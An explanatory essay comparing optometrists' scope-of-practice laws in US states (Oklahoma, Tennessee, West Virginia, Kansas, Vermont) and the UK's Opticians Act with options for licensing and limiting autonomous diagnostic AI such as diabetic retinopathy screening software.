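# Optometry's scope-of-practice laws as a model for restricting autonomous diagnostic AI

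## Eye-care professions, their licences and diagnostic software

Optometrists are the eye-care professionals most people see first. They test sight, prescribe glasses and contact lenses, look for eye disease and, in some places, treat it, but they are not physicians. The law lists the acts they may perform and leaves the rest, especially eye surgery, mostly to physicians. The limits vary between US states, and the United Kingdom has its own.

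Software has begun to do part of the same work. In 2018 US regulators authorised a program that analyses a photograph of the back of the eye and decides, with no clinician checking the result, whether a person with diabetes should see an eye specialist. Newer systems cover much more of medicine, and legislators are debating what any of them may do alone. Optometry law is an old precedent that lets optometrists diagnose on their own judgement as long as they keep to defined acts. The same method might show how to restrict software.

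### Who does what in eye care

A 55-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes might go to an optometrist because road signs have gone blurry. The optometrist tries different lenses in front of each eye and asks which makes the letters sharper. This is refraction, which measures the lens power needed to correct a person's sight. Her prescription has changed a little. The optometrist then widens her pupils with drops, looks at the retina (the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye) and sees small bleeds. The visit, which until now had nothing to do with disease, becomes medical eye care. The optometrist suspects diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the retina's blood vessels, and refers her to an ophthalmologist, a physician who specialises in the eye and may operate on it. A dispensing optician, called simply an optician in the US, uses the new prescription to fit her glasses.

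According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Glossary of Terms*, last revised in 2009, an ophthalmologist has spent at least four years in medical school and four more in residency, while an optometrist has taken a four-year course at an optometry college. The glossary describes optometrists as dealing mainly with refractive problems and managing "limited" eye disease. George's *Optometrist Scope of Practice*, a 2026 memo from the National Conference of State Legislatures to the Vermont legislature, describes a much broader role, in which optometrists train to examine, diagnose, treat and manage eye disease and provide more than two thirds of primary eye care in the US. Neither account is quite neutral, since the Academy is the ophthalmologists' own body and the two-thirds figure comes from the optometrists' association.

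Britain relies heavily on optometrists because they far outnumber ophthalmologists. *The optical professions and how they are regulated*, an undated guide from the Association of Optometrists, lists around 16,000 optometrists, mostly in high-street practices, about 2,700 ophthalmologists, mostly in hospitals, and some 6,000 dispensing opticians. Only about 370 of the optometrists had taken the further training that lets them prescribe medicines independently.

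The woman's visit had three steps: measuring, diagnosing, and acting on the diagnosis. They are easy to confuse when one person does nearly all of them, but the law can assign each to a different person. It can restrict even measuring. The UK regulator, the General Optical Council, said in 2013 that only a registered optometrist, a registered medical practitioner or a student optometrist may carry out the refraction in a sight test, according to the Association of Optometrists' *FAQs for members on the GOC’s review of the Opticians Act*. The Council later consulted on letting dispensing opticians do it. An optometrist who is allowed to diagnose a disease may also have no right to treat it. Vermont lets optometrists diagnose and prescribe but not perform laser procedures, which some other states allow.

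### Licence, title and scope

A licence is the state's permission to practise a profession. To get one in any US state, an optometrist must earn a Doctor of Optometry degree and pass a three-part national examination. In the north-eastern states that George compares, optometrists must renew their licences every one to three years. A protected title is a name, such as "optometrist" in the UK, that the law reserves for people or firms on the official register. Scope of practice is the set of acts that a licensed professional may lawfully perform.

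Unauthorised practice and misuse of a title can be separate offences. Pennsylvania's ban on unauthorised medical practice, as the law firm Cooley (2026) describes it, covers both practising medicine and using a title to present oneself as authorised to practise it. The General Optical Council (2022) warns that a UK company also commits an offence if it uses a protected title without registering. Pennsylvania has already used rules of this kind against software. In an interview in Healthcare Innovation's *States Putting More Scrutiny on Patient-Facing AI Use Cases*, Mazur describes the state's lawsuit against an AI platform over its claim to provide psychiatry services.

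A physician's licence covers all of medicine and surgery, so an ophthalmologist could in principle set a broken arm without breaking any licensing law. An optometrist's licence covers only specified activities. Vermont's statute lists examining the eye and visual system, diagnosing and correcting its anomalies, prescribing suitable drugs, removing superficial foreign bodies, and managing certain types of glaucoma in patients aged 16 or over. These limits are of different kinds, based on how deep a foreign body sits, the type of disease, and the patient's age.

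### Diabetic retinopathy, and software that looks for it

High blood sugar damages the small vessels that feed the retina. They leak or close up, and the eye grows fragile replacements that bleed easily, according to the National Eye Institute's *Diabetic Retinopathy*. Over time, more than half of people with diabetes develop the condition. Screening is useful because the early stages usually have no noticeable symptoms and because treatment works. In an early trial cited in the American Diabetes Association's *Retinopathy, Neuropathy, and Foot Care* (2026), laser treatment reduced severe vision loss from 15.9% of untreated eyes to 6.4% of treated eyes in people with the advanced form of the disease, in which new vessels grow. Treatment usually can't restore lost sight, so the disease needs to be found before the patient notices a problem.

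The Association recommends a full eye examination, with dilated pupils, at diagnosis for people with type 2 diabetes and five years after onset for people with type 1. An ophthalmologist or an optometrist may do it. The Association recommends repeating the examination every year, or every one to two years for patients with clear results and well-controlled blood sugar. In 2024, 589 million people had diabetes, and the world has about 233,000 ophthalmologists, according to a review of AI screening in the journal Retinal Physician. England has a national programme in which trained graders, most of whom never meet the patient, read photographs of the retina. It screened 2.2 million people in 2017–18, nearly 83% of those it invited. The US has no such programme, and fewer than two thirds of American adults with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule.

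Software is well suited to reading retinal photographs because the signs of the disease are visible in them and the question is narrow. Assistive software produces output that a clinician reviews before anyone acts on it. For example, it might mark suspicious spots for an optometrist, who then studies the photograph and decides. Software is autonomous if its answer takes effect without a clinician reviewing that case.

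The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first autonomous system for diabetic retinopathy, IDx-DR, in April 2018. Staff in an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes with a particular model of retinal camera. If the software detects more than mild retinopathy, it refers the patient to an eye-care professional; otherwise, it recommends screening again in 12 months (American College of Physicians, *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems*, 2018). The trade magazine CLP noted at the time that no earlier device had given a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image or results. The FDA has since cleared two rivals, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, and IDx-DR is now sold as LumineticsCore.

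Of the three steps of the eye examination, IDx-DR performs only diagnosis, and only for one disease. Somebody else takes the measurement, and a specialist handles treatment. Negative results deserve more attention than they tend to get, because telling a patient to come back in a year is also a way of acting on a diagnosis. If the result is wrong, that retina may go unexamined for another twelve months.

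The same program can be assistive for some patients and autonomous for others. The review in Retinal Physician describes an arrangement that British researchers tested, in which software examines the screening photographs first. Every photograph it flags goes to a human grader, and people check a random tenth of those it clears. The software alone decides the result for the other nine tenths, although most people describing such a scheme would call it human-supervised.

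Official definitions of autonomous medical software differ. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, guides the wording of US billing codes and classifies software by its output. Its lowest "autonomous" level includes programs that recommend a diagnosis which a physician must accept or reject. Draft legislation that Utah's AI policy office posted in November 2026 looks instead at what the clinician does. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that the draft counts a system as autonomous when it diagnoses, treats or prescribes without a licensed provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual". If an optometrist checks every diagnosis a retinal program recommends, the program would therefore be autonomous under Appendix S but assistive under Utah's draft. Utah's test is more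 useful for deciding what software may do alone, because it depends on whether a licensed provider checks each patient's output.

Even so, the software is not a substitute for the optometrist in the woman's visit. The American Diabetes Association accepts the authorised systems for screening, but says that photographs do not replace a full eye examination and that the best way to use such screening is still unsettled. An optometrist examining the retina for bleeds may also notice optic nerve damage, a sign of glaucoma, and diabetes nearly doubles the risk of the most common form of that disease. A result of "negative for more than mild diabetic retinopathy" carries no information about glaucoma, but a patient could easily take it to mean that her eyes are fine.

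### Professional law and device law

Two bodies of law are relevant to a program like this one. Professional law governs who may hold a licence to practise, what acts the licence covers, and what happens to those who exceed its limits. Device law governs the products companies sell, including whether they are safe and effective for their stated purpose. According to the legal news service Law360, US states oversee the practice of medicine and the federal government oversees medical devices. Each state has its own optometry board. In Britain, the Opticians Act 1989 governs optometrists and dispensing opticians, while the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates devices.

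Federal rules treat retinal diagnostic programs as products. The eCFR, the online federal code, defines a "retinal diagnostic software device" as prescription software that evaluates images of the eye to screen for retinal disease. The prescription requirement has prevented conflict between federal device rules and professional licensing laws, because a licensed practitioner orders the use of the software even if none reads the image.

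The FDA authorises a medical device for particular indications for use, which specify the patients, condition, equipment and users that its clearance covers. These indications resemble Vermont's list for optometrists, but they chiefly bind the company that sells the device, whereas an optometrist who goes outside the list breaks the law personally. The difference arises because Congress provided in the federal statute that nothing in it limits a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer a lawfully marketed device "for any condition or disease", as the law-firm blog Health Law Advisor points out. State scope laws still apply to that practitioner, but when autonomous software replaces the practitioner, it is not obvious whom those laws would bind.

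Utah has already run into this difficulty with prescription medicines. The state is testing a system from the company Doctronic that handles renewals of existing prescriptions. The state's medical licensing board objected on the basis of professional law, arguing that only licensed doctors may prescribe or renew, and in April 2026 it recommended that the state suspend the pilot. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request in November. Some legal experts told Law360 that the FDA is choosing not to oversee medical chatbots at all. If they are right, this kind of software could end up with no device regulator willing to oversee it and a professional regulator whose statutes cover only people.

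Device law has worked so far largely because the products were narrow. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) write that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, most of them for tightly defined tasks. They argue that generative models strain that framework because they can move from one field of medicine to another, and they would rather license clinical AI as states license practitioners. That leaves open what kind of licence to use. One modelled on the physician's would restrict the AI very little. The optometrist's is a closer fit, since it allows independent diagnosis but limits practice to specified acts, diseases and patients.

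Proposals to license clinical AI already exist. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa this year, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel have called for a federal office that would license such systems for a defined scope, a plan Bergman explained to Penn LDI, a health-policy institute. ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) describes a bill in Congress that would let AI qualify as a prescriber wherever the state authorises it and the FDA approves it.

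## How US states define what an optometrist may do

States define the practice of medicine broadly enough to cover almost any treatment of disease, including eye disease. Each state's optometry act makes exceptions to that definition, so optometrists may do only what the act specifies. Anything new is off limits to them until the act allows it.

The wording of recent laws reflects this rule. A South Dakota Legislature bill lists procedures for optometrists, including laser procedures, and provides that performing any of them "does not constitute the practice of medicine" when a licensed optometrist does it. That provision would be unnecessary if the procedures didn't otherwise count as medicine. Louisiana previously allowed only licensed physicians to perform eye surgery, according to a Louisiana Legislature digest of the bill that opened some eye surgery to optometrists.

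The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to amendments to the scope of practice for optometrists* (2026) bans optometrists by default from performing "any ophthalmic surgeries, with or without the use of lasers", except those the act itself permits. It names 23 forbidden procedures, from laser sight correction to removing an eye, but only as examples. Vermont's optometrists would therefore have no right to perform a newly invented eye operation until the legislature added it to the permitted list.

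### From glasses to lasers

Minnesota passed the first optometry act in 1901. It defined the profession as the use of "subjective and objective mechanical means" to measure how the eye focuses, which covered little more than refraction. By 1924 every state and the District of Columbia had a licensing law. Cooper's *Forty-Year History of Scope Expansion into Medical Eye Care* traces how these laws later expanded. Cooper worked on state legislation for the American Optometric Association and writes as an advocate, though the dates are a matter of record.

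States began by allowing optometrists to use diagnostic drugs, which help them examine the eye, such as drops that widen the pupil or numb the surface. Rhode Island allowed these in 1971, and Maryland was the last state to do so, in 1989. Before 1971, attorneys general in Indiana (1946) and New Jersey (1968) had read their states' existing acts as allowing some drugs.

The right to diagnose came more quietly, through changes in statutory wording. Older acts let an optometrist "detect", "recognize" or "ascertain" disease but then required a referral to a physician, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. Legislatures replaced these words with "diagnose" one state at a time, and Vermont was the last to do so, in 2004. A positive result from IDx-DR still leads to a referral, much as an optometrist's finding did under the older acts.

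West Virginia was the first state to let optometrists prescribe drugs as treatment, in 1976, and the District of Columbia was the last jurisdiction to do so, in 1998. Few legislatures granted full prescribing authority at once. Twenty-six states first allowed only topical drugs (drops and ointments), and optometrists had to seek authority to prescribe pills later. Utah's 1991 law required optometrists to prescribe under protocols agreed with a supervising ophthalmologist, but the state repealed that requirement six years later. North Dakota's 1979 law on diagnostic drops included an expiry date, which the state removed before the law expired. Cooper counts more than 180 expansions between 1971 and 2011 and no case in which a legislature later reversed one.

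Surgery was harder, partly because many acts banned it without defining it. West Virginia's 1976 law did this, but optometrists there could still remove grit from the surface of the eye, on the view that surgery means cutting, stitching or anaesthetic injections. Iowa explicitly allowed the removal of superficial foreign bodies in its act in 1985, and most states eventually did something similar. The main reason was billing, because insurers classed these small procedures as surgery and optometrists wanted to be paid for them.

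A dispute over lasers in Oklahoma tested the default rule. The state's optometry act neither allowed nor banned surgery. In 1988 the state optometry board decided that qualified optometrists could use lasers, and the next year it approved a certification process. The state medical association objected, and Medicare and Medicaid stopped paying optometrists for laser work until the board formally ruled in 1994 that lasers were within scope. The medical licensing board then sued. In 1997, after optometrists had been using lasers for about nine years, a district judge held that the act did not authorise laser surgery and that only the legislature could do so. The legislature authorised it in 1998, except for work on the retina, LASIK (laser reshaping of the cornea to correct sight) and cosmetic eyelid surgery.

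Six years later, Oklahoma had the same dispute over scalpels. The attorney general concluded that a statute allowing optometrists to perform laser surgery did not allow any other kind. Within weeks the legislature added non-laser procedures and left the optometry board to define them by rule. So optometrists in Oklahoma could not perform a procedure just because the statute didn't rule it out, even if the board thought they could. In Indiana, by contrast, the board read an open-ended statute as covering lasers, and the attorney general agreed in 2019, according to *States with Laser Surgical Privileges*, a list on the Vermont legislature's website. How firmly a state can limit optometrists to what the statute grants therefore depends on the wording of the grant, and a vague one leaves the board plenty of room to interpret it.

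Kentucky's optometrists learned from Oklahoma and drafted a bill that was less open to dispute. The state's 2011 law allows laser and other eye surgery except for 17 named procedures, and confirms the optometry board's power to interpret the act. This reverses Vermont's default for eye surgery. Kentucky optometrists could probably perform a new operation introduced in 2030 once the board had set the training requirements, unless one of the 17 exclusions covered it.

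### Tennessee's list and West Virginia's schools

Most of the recent bills concern the same three laser treatments, which a Kansas Legislature note describes. Capsulotomy makes a small opening in the lens capsule, the membrane around the eye's lens, when the capsule has clouded after cataract surgery. Trabeculoplasty lowers pressure inside the eye in certain kinds of glaucoma by helping fluid drain. Peripheral iridotomy makes a hole in the iris to relieve a block at the pupil.

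Tennessee's legislature narrowed its 2026 optometry bill before passing it. The January version of the Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 2076* (2026) would have let optometrists perform surgery "as approved by the board", apart from a list of exclusions, many of which covered only non-laser surgery. In March the Senate extended most of those exclusions to lasers and required optometrists to get board certification before operating with one. The House then limited laser surgery to the three treatments, according to Legilist's summary of the amendments, *HB 1952* (2026). The governor signed the bill in April, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2028, according to Eyes On Eyecare's *Tennessee passes OD bill authorizing in-office laser procedures* (2026). The Tennessee Department of Health's list of new laws, *2026 Legislative Wrap* (2026), still uses the January bill's caption,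 which doesn't mention the limit on lasers.

Tennessee's legislature has decided which three laser operations an optometrist may perform, and adding a fourth would require a new law. The text that the Senate passed requires applicants to prove that they have completed the "necessary" classroom and clinical training at an accredited optometry school, but it doesn't specify the hours or number of procedures, so the board has to set these by rule. The text also allows surgical procedures "as determined by the board based on an optometrist's education, training, and experience". The board therefore decides whether an optometrist may perform a small operation with a blade that appears on neither the permitted nor the forbidden list.

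West Virginia makes training central to an optometrist's scope of practice. The West Virginia Legislature's *§30-8-9. Scope of practice* lets licensees perform the procedures they were "taught and trained" to do through accredited optometry schools. The principle is easy to defend but hard to apply, because the clause doesn't specify how many schools have to teach a procedure, or whether a lecture counts as training. Read literally, it gives two optometrists with the same licence different scopes, depending on where and when they studied. The West Virginia Legislature's *West Virginia Code §30-8*, which defines the profession for the whole article, drops the personal wording and refers to procedures that accredited schools teach. It's also unclear how far the training clause extends to surgery, because the same section bans surgery "except as provided in this article", and the clause is part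 of the article.

The board is the natural body to resolve these questions, and it has used a workable test before. The American Optometric Association reports that in 2023 the board began writing rules under a power that covered any procedure taught at half of the accredited schools. The statute's training clause has no such threshold. The schools decide a good deal before the board meets, because they choose what to teach. George counts 25 accredited schools in 16 states, and West Virginia's legislature controls few if any of their courses.

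West Virginia covers lasers in a separate article, the West Virginia Legislature's *West Virginia Code §30-8B*, rather than under the training clause. The article lists the same three treatments as Tennessee's law, but unlike Tennessee, it lets the state board add a laser procedure if the FDA has approved it and it has gained accepted use in eye care. The board may treat the procedure's inclusion in one accredited school's curriculum as evidence of accepted use. The West Virginia Board of Optometry's *Laser Certification* page lists two approved courses, run by schools in Oklahoma and Kentucky, which both allowed optometrists to use lasers before West Virginia did.

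Cooper argues that because most legislators have no clinical training, they should set general limits and let the practitioner decide when to refer a patient or which drug to use. That is reasonable for a professional who answers to a board and to a legal standard of care. Tennessee and Kansas both hold optometrists to the standard of a physician doing the same work, which reduces the risk of granting them broad authority. But a list of permitted procedures is easier for outsiders to check. An insurer, a patient or a court can see that iridotomy is on the list, whereas checking a clause that defines scope by training means finding out what a particular school taught in a particular year.

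The list also suits diagnostic software far better, since a device's indications for use already take much the same form. Permission to do whatever its training covered would hardly restrict a general medical model, since that training may include most of medicine. Software also has no equivalent of an accredited optometry school, where an outside body has approved the curriculum. A legislature that borrowed West Virginia's clause for AI would have to create one first.

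### Kansas and Vermont

Kansas used to bar optometrists from performing surgery, "including the use of lasers for surgical purposes", with a few small exceptions. The Kansas Legislature's *House Bill No. 2223* (2026), signed on 12 March, replaced the ban with a list of permitted procedures, including capsulotomy and trabeculoplasty, and a list of forbidden ones, such as retinal surgery and corneal transplants. The optometry board may permit a procedure on neither list by rule if it falls within optometrists' education and training.

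Before the board can add a procedure to the list, a committee of three optometrists and three ophthalmologists, with a non-voting chair, must recommend it as appropriate. If the committee decides by majority, no addition can pass without at least one ophthalmologist's vote. Iridotomy is the obvious candidate. An earlier version of the bill granted it, but the signed act neither grants nor forbids it, so Kansas optometrists can't perform it now but might be able to later without new legislation. This seems a better compromise than either Tennessee's or West Virginia's, because the list can grow, but only with the agreement of some people who have no interest in expanding it. Kansas also requires optometrists with the new credential to report the outcome of every procedure each quarter until mid-2031.

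Vermont wrote the most detailed law of the four. It adds the three lasers, some injections and some minor surgery, and sets many of the limits as physical measurements. For example, an optometrist may repair a cut eyelid if the cut is no longer than 2.5 centimetres, no deeper than the muscle that closes the eye, and clear of the lid margin and tear ducts. An optometrist needs a new specialty on top of the ordinary licence to do any of this. George, writing before the bill passed, had found no state with an advanced level of optometry licence. To get the specialty, an optometrist must perform each laser treatment at least twice on live patients under supervision. West Virginia's minimum is four or five of each.

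| State and year | Laser treatments granted | Who can add another | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, 2025 | Capsulotomy, trabeculoplasty, iridotomy | Optometry board | In force |
| Kansas, 2026 | Capsulotomy, trabeculoplasty | Optometry board, after the mixed committee recommends it | On publication in the statute book |
| Tennessee, 2026 | Capsulotomy, trabeculoplasty, iridotomy | Legislature | 1 January 2028 |
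| Vermont, 2026 | Capsulotomy, trabeculoplasty, iridotomy | Legislature | 1 July 2028 |

### Counting the laser states

By the American Optometric Association's count, Kansas was the fifteenth state to allow optometrists to use lasers, Tennessee the sixteenth and Vermont, in June 2026, the seventeenth. The Association had not announced an eighteenth by late October. New Hampshire's governor vetoed a bill to allow the same three treatments in April.

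Seventeen is a reasonable count of the states that allow optometrists to perform laser treatments in some form. Lower counts can also be correct, because the permissions differ so much. *States with Laser Surgical Privileges* gives the legal basis for the fourteen states that came before Kansas. It includes Indiana because of a board's interpretation and an attorney general's opinion, and Alaska because its board decides what is in scope. A count of only statutes that name laser procedures would leave out both states. A count of states that allow all three laser treatments would exclude Mississippi, which lists only capsulotomy, and Arkansas, South Dakota and Kansas, which list two.

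Tennessee and Vermont have passed their laws, but optometrists in those states cannot use the new authority until 2028. At the end of 2026, therefore, an optometrist could lawfully perform one of these treatments in at most fifteen states.

### What happens after the diagnosis

Suppose a man in New Hampshire had cataract surgery two years ago, and his sight has turned hazy again. His optometrist examines the eye and finds that the lens capsule has clouded. Optometrists in every state can now make this diagnosis without a physician's confirmation, but in New Hampshire she may not perform the treatment, a capsulotomy. She has to refer him to an ophthalmologist, even if she learned the procedure at optometry school and could have done it in her own office.

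The vetoed bill, the New Hampshire General Court's *HB349* (2026), would have let a New Hampshire optometrist perform the procedure once the state board had certified her. In neighbouring Vermont, optometrists who hold the new specialty will be able to perform it from July 2028. The patient's condition and diagnosis are the same in both states. The two professions have lobbied hard over whether the referral makes him safer.

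State law can also let an optometrist provide some of the care her patients need and require her to refer them for the rest. A Kansas optometrist with the right credential may open a clouded lens capsule but must refer a patient who needs an iridotomy. She may not remove a cataract, but the Kansas act lets her care for the patient before and after the operation. In West Virginia, an optometrist with a laser certificate may treat a clouded capsule in an adult but must refer a child with the same condition to an ophthalmologist.

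## How UK law restricts the sight test, and who may act on a diagnosis

Optometrists in the US may do only what their state's optometry act specifies, whereas British law reserves a few acts for people on a professional register and lets anyone do the rest unless another law forbids it. Britain has no general ban on practising medicine without a licence, so Parliament never had to exempt optometrists from one.

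A restricted function is an act that only people on a named professional register may perform. The Opticians Act 1989 establishes most of those in eye care.

| Restricted function | Who may perform it | Some exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Testing another person's sight | Doctors and optometrists | Medical students and trainee optometrists |
| Fitting contact lenses | Doctors, optometrists and dispensing opticians | Medical students and trainees |
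| Selling glasses or contact lenses | Doctors, optometrists and dispensing opticians, or people they supervise | Simple reading glasses for people aged 16 or over |

Anyone who breaks these rules risks a fine at level 5, the top of the standard scale. The Act also protects titles, including "optometrist" and "dispensing optician". A shopkeeper who sells glasses under the title "optician" alone also risks prosecution, because the Act treats the word as a claim to be registered unless the seller can prove that customers had no reasonable grounds to believe it.

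The General Optical Council's *Rules and regulations* page summarises the Act's offences as four: the three in the table, and pretending to be registered. Diagnosing or treating an eye disease isn't an offence under the Act, so a person with no qualifications could look at a photograph of someone's retina and say it shows glaucoma, as long as they didn't pretend to be registered.

Many people in the profession would like the law to restrict more activities. In 2022 the General Optical Council asked whether the Opticians Act needed changing. Its *GOC response to call for evidence on the Opticians Act* (2023) reports that more than 95% of those who answered the question on sight testing wanted it to stay restricted. Some also wanted to restrict interpreting test results, triaging patients and referring them to hospital.

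The Council added nothing to the list of restricted activities. It saw a case in principle for restricting the newer clinical services, in which optometrists make treatment decisions that hospitals used to make, but it thought the evidence was too weak and expected the services to be hard to define in law. It also noted that NHS bodies already check the quality of the services they buy, and that its own professional standards cover everything an optometrist does, restricted or not. It planned to ask for a way to recommend additions to the list without waiting for a new act of Parliament, in case conditions change.

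These protections are much weaker for diagnostic software. An optometrist who misreads a scan answers to the Council for it, even though reading scans isn't a restricted function. A software company normally isn't on the Council's register, so its standards don't bind the company. If the company sells its results directly to private patients, no NHS body checks the service either, and device law is nearly the only protection left. If the Council had restricted the interpretation of test results, as some respondents asked, autonomous retinal software would probably have needed an exemption before anyone in Britain could use it.

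### What counts as testing sight

Section 36 of the *Opticians Act 1989* defines testing sight by its purpose, which is to find out whether a person has a defect of sight and to correct any defect with "an optical appliance prescribed on the basis of the determination". An optical appliance is anything designed to correct or relieve such a defect, in practice glasses or contact lenses.

A driving examiner who asks a candidate to read a distant number plate is therefore not testing sight in the legal sense, because no prescription will follow. A dispensing optician who refracts a customer to find out why new glasses feel wrong is not testing sight either. The General Optical Council's *Statement on testing of sight* (2013) confirms that dispensing opticians may refract to verify a prescription issued by an optometrist or doctor. A dispensing optician who used the same refraction to write a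 new prescription would commit an offence.

In *The law in practice*, the trade magazine Optician raises a small textual problem with this reading. The Act defines "prescribed" as prescribed by rules made under the Act, and on that meaning the definition of testing sight barely makes sense, since no rule prescribes a particular person's glasses. But the definitions in section 36 apply "unless the context otherwise requires", and here the context surely requires a different meaning. The Council's reading, which depends on whether a prescription will follow, is the sensible one.

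The definition has the odd result that British optical law restricts software that works out a lens power more tightly than software that looks for a blinding disease. A program that measured a customer's eyes and issued a prescription for glasses would be testing sight. A program that examines retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy doesn't test sight, because its purpose isn't to prescribe anything, so the Act restricts it no more than it restricts the human graders in England's screening programme.

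The College of Optometrists, the professional body for optometrists, asked the General Optical Council to have the Act state explicitly that automated sight testing is restricted. The Council replied that this was unnecessary because the restriction already applies "regardless of the methods used". The 1989 regulations on sight testing support this reading. They require every prescription for glasses to carry the name and practice address of the doctor or optometrist who tested the patient's sight, and a prescription produced by software alone would have no such name on it.

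### Why a sight test includes a search for disease

The definition of a sight test covers only refraction. The health check comes from section 26 of the *Opticians Act 1989*, which lets ministers require whoever tests a person's sight to look for "injury, disease or abnormality in the eye or elsewhere". The words "or elsewhere" matter because an eye examination can reveal general illnesses such as diabetes and high blood pressure.

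Ministers used this power in *The Sight Testing (Examination and Prescription) (No. 2) Regulations 1989*. When an optometrist tests sight, she must examine the outside of the eye and the area around it, then the inside, using an ophthalmoscope (a hand-held instrument for looking at the retina) or any other suitable means. She must also do any further examinations that seem clinically necessary. Afterwards she must give the patient a written statement confirming that she has done these examinations and stating whether she is referring the patient to a doctor. A doctor who tests sight at a hospital or clinic while diagnosing or treating eye disease is exempt, since that patient is already getting medical care.

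Under the Act, an optometrist also can't charge before the test or make the customer agree to buy glasses from a particular shop. No fee is due until she has carried out her duties, so an optometrist who refracts a customer but skips the health check has no right to be paid.

The 55-year-old woman with diabetes who found road signs blurry shows why Britain ties refraction to an eye health check. She wanted new glasses, and if a shop could sell her a refraction on its own, she might well have bought that and left with undetected small bleeds in her retina. Because the law requires both, her demand for glasses also gets her retina examined. Respondents to the Council cited a 2005 study by Bowling and colleagues, which found that optometrists made 95% of hospital referrals for suspected glaucoma. That figure shows how heavily Britain relies on optometrists to find disease, but not that the same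 person must do the refraction and examine the retina.

### The 2023 decision on refraction

Dispensing opticians asked to do the refraction part of the sight test. The Council's 2013 statement barred optometrists from delegating any part of the test to them, even under supervision. The Council asked whether to let dispensing opticians refract while an optometrist or doctor kept responsibility for the rest of the test.

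The General Optical Council received 353 responses to its 2022 exercise, and 341 of them answered this question. Sixty per cent said no, 26% would have allowed it under the oversight of an optometrist or doctor, and 9% would have allowed it without restrictions. These percentages reflect who took part more than the merits of a change. Optometrists made up just over half of those who answered, and only 25 of the 179 supported any change, compared with 52 of the 75 dispensing opticians.

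Organisations were split too. The Royal College of Ophthalmologists saw a case for letting dispensing opticians refract under oversight, because competence should determine who does a task. The Welsh Government wanted the change so that optometrists would have more time for clinical work. The College of Optometrists, the sight-loss charity RNIB and Specsavers, a large chain of opticians, opposed it. Few members of the public responded, so the Council commissioned separate research, in which most people were willing to accept the change if dispensing opticians were properly trained and there were safeguards such as supervision.

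The Council refused in April 2023, although it was satisfied that dispensing opticians could learn to refract competently. It worried mainly that disease, "including subtle clues about eye health", might be missed if one person refracted and another did the rest of the test. Some of these clues come from retinoscopy, in which the examiner shines a light into the eye and watches how the reflection moves to measure the lens power a patient needs. A dull or uneven reflection can also be a sign that the lens of the eye is clouding, and an optometrist who notices this will look harder at the lens a few minutes later. The Council thought the risk would remain even with further training and an optometrist supervising.

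The Association of British Dispensing Opticians (ABDO) called the decision disappointing. Its chief executive, Alistair Bridge, said dispensing opticians would have refracted only after training and under an optometrist's oversight, "thus guaranteeing patient safety". Bridge thought many respondents had mistaken a limited change for a threat to optometrists and to the combined test, which ABDO supports.

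ABDO's guarantee is too strong, because an optometrist in the next room can check the lens powers that a dispensing optician writes down but can't check a retinoscopy reflection she didn't see. The Council's case has weaknesses too. The clinical research it commissioned found that automatic machines are increasingly replacing retinoscopy, and an optometrist who relies on a machine's reading loses the same clues. The Council also accepted, in the same document, that the Act doesn't specifically prohibit splitting a sight test between different people, places or times, so two optometrists in different towns could apparently share one, with the same loss of continuity.

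There was also little evidence. Asked whether they knew of any data on separating refraction from the health check, only a fifth of those who answered said yes, and none of the studies they sent in tested the arrangement dispensing opticians wanted. One Italian study suggested that around 20% of patients might have eye disease that would go unnoticed without a health check at the same time as refraction, but ABDO wanted to keep the health check. The refusal was a precaution, and a defensible one for a safety regulator, because the people asking for change also had little evidence that it would benefit patients.

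The Council refused people it considered capable of refracting, so its reasoning could also exclude accurate software. Even if a company showed that its program refracts as accurately as any optometrist, the Council could object that nobody would be looking at the eye during the refraction. Tests of sensitivity and specificity for a single disease would not answer that objection, because they don't measure what else a clinician would have noticed. The Council hasn't settled the question. The Association of Optometrists' *GOC consultation on the proposed update to the testing of sight statement* summarises a 2026 consultation in which the Council proposed letting trained assistants operate automatic refraction machines but not carry out the subjective refraction, in which the patient compares lenses, for a prescription.

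### How optometrists gain authority to treat

British optometrists can treat eye disease without a statute listing which diseases they may treat. According to Optician's *Legislation and the optometrist*, a change to the General Optical Council's rules in 2000 formally allowed them to decide not to refer a patient with an eye abnormality and to treat it themselves. At first this made little practical difference, because they had access to so few medicines. Medicines law is still the main statutory limit on what they can do.

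Any registered optometrist may supply non-prescription medicines. In an emergency, she may also supply a few prescription medicines, such as certain antibiotic eye drops, or sign an order for a pharmacy to fill. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Extend medicines for optometrists and contact lens opticians* (2025) gives the full lists, which are as specific as any in an American optometry act. Chloramphenicol eye drops, for example, may contain no more than 0.5% of the drug. Since 2005, optometrists with extra training have been able to supply more medicines, but only nine people in England hold that qualification. The department proposed letting all optometrists supply most of those medicines instead. The change was still a proposal in May 2026, when the College of Optometrists' *Prescription for change* (2026) discussed how it would affect practice.

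Most optometrists who want to treat more disease train as independent prescribers, who can prescribe on their own judgement. Regulation 214 of *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012* lets them prescribe any prescription-only medicine except those given by injection or infusion and a class of tightly controlled drugs that includes morphine and fentanyl. The regulation doesn't limit them to eye medicines, so on its wording alone an optometrist could prescribe tablets for a stomach ulcer. The Council prevents this by enforcing the professional requirement that optometrists stay within their own scope of practice. Scope of practice in Britain therefore depends partly on what the individual is competent to do, much as it does under West Virginia's training clause.

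The number of prescribers has grown quickly since courses began in 2009. The Association of Optometrists' undated guide gives the number as about 370, but the department counted 2,010 across the UK in March 2025. More than a third of Scotland's optometrists can prescribe independently, compared with about 8% of England's.

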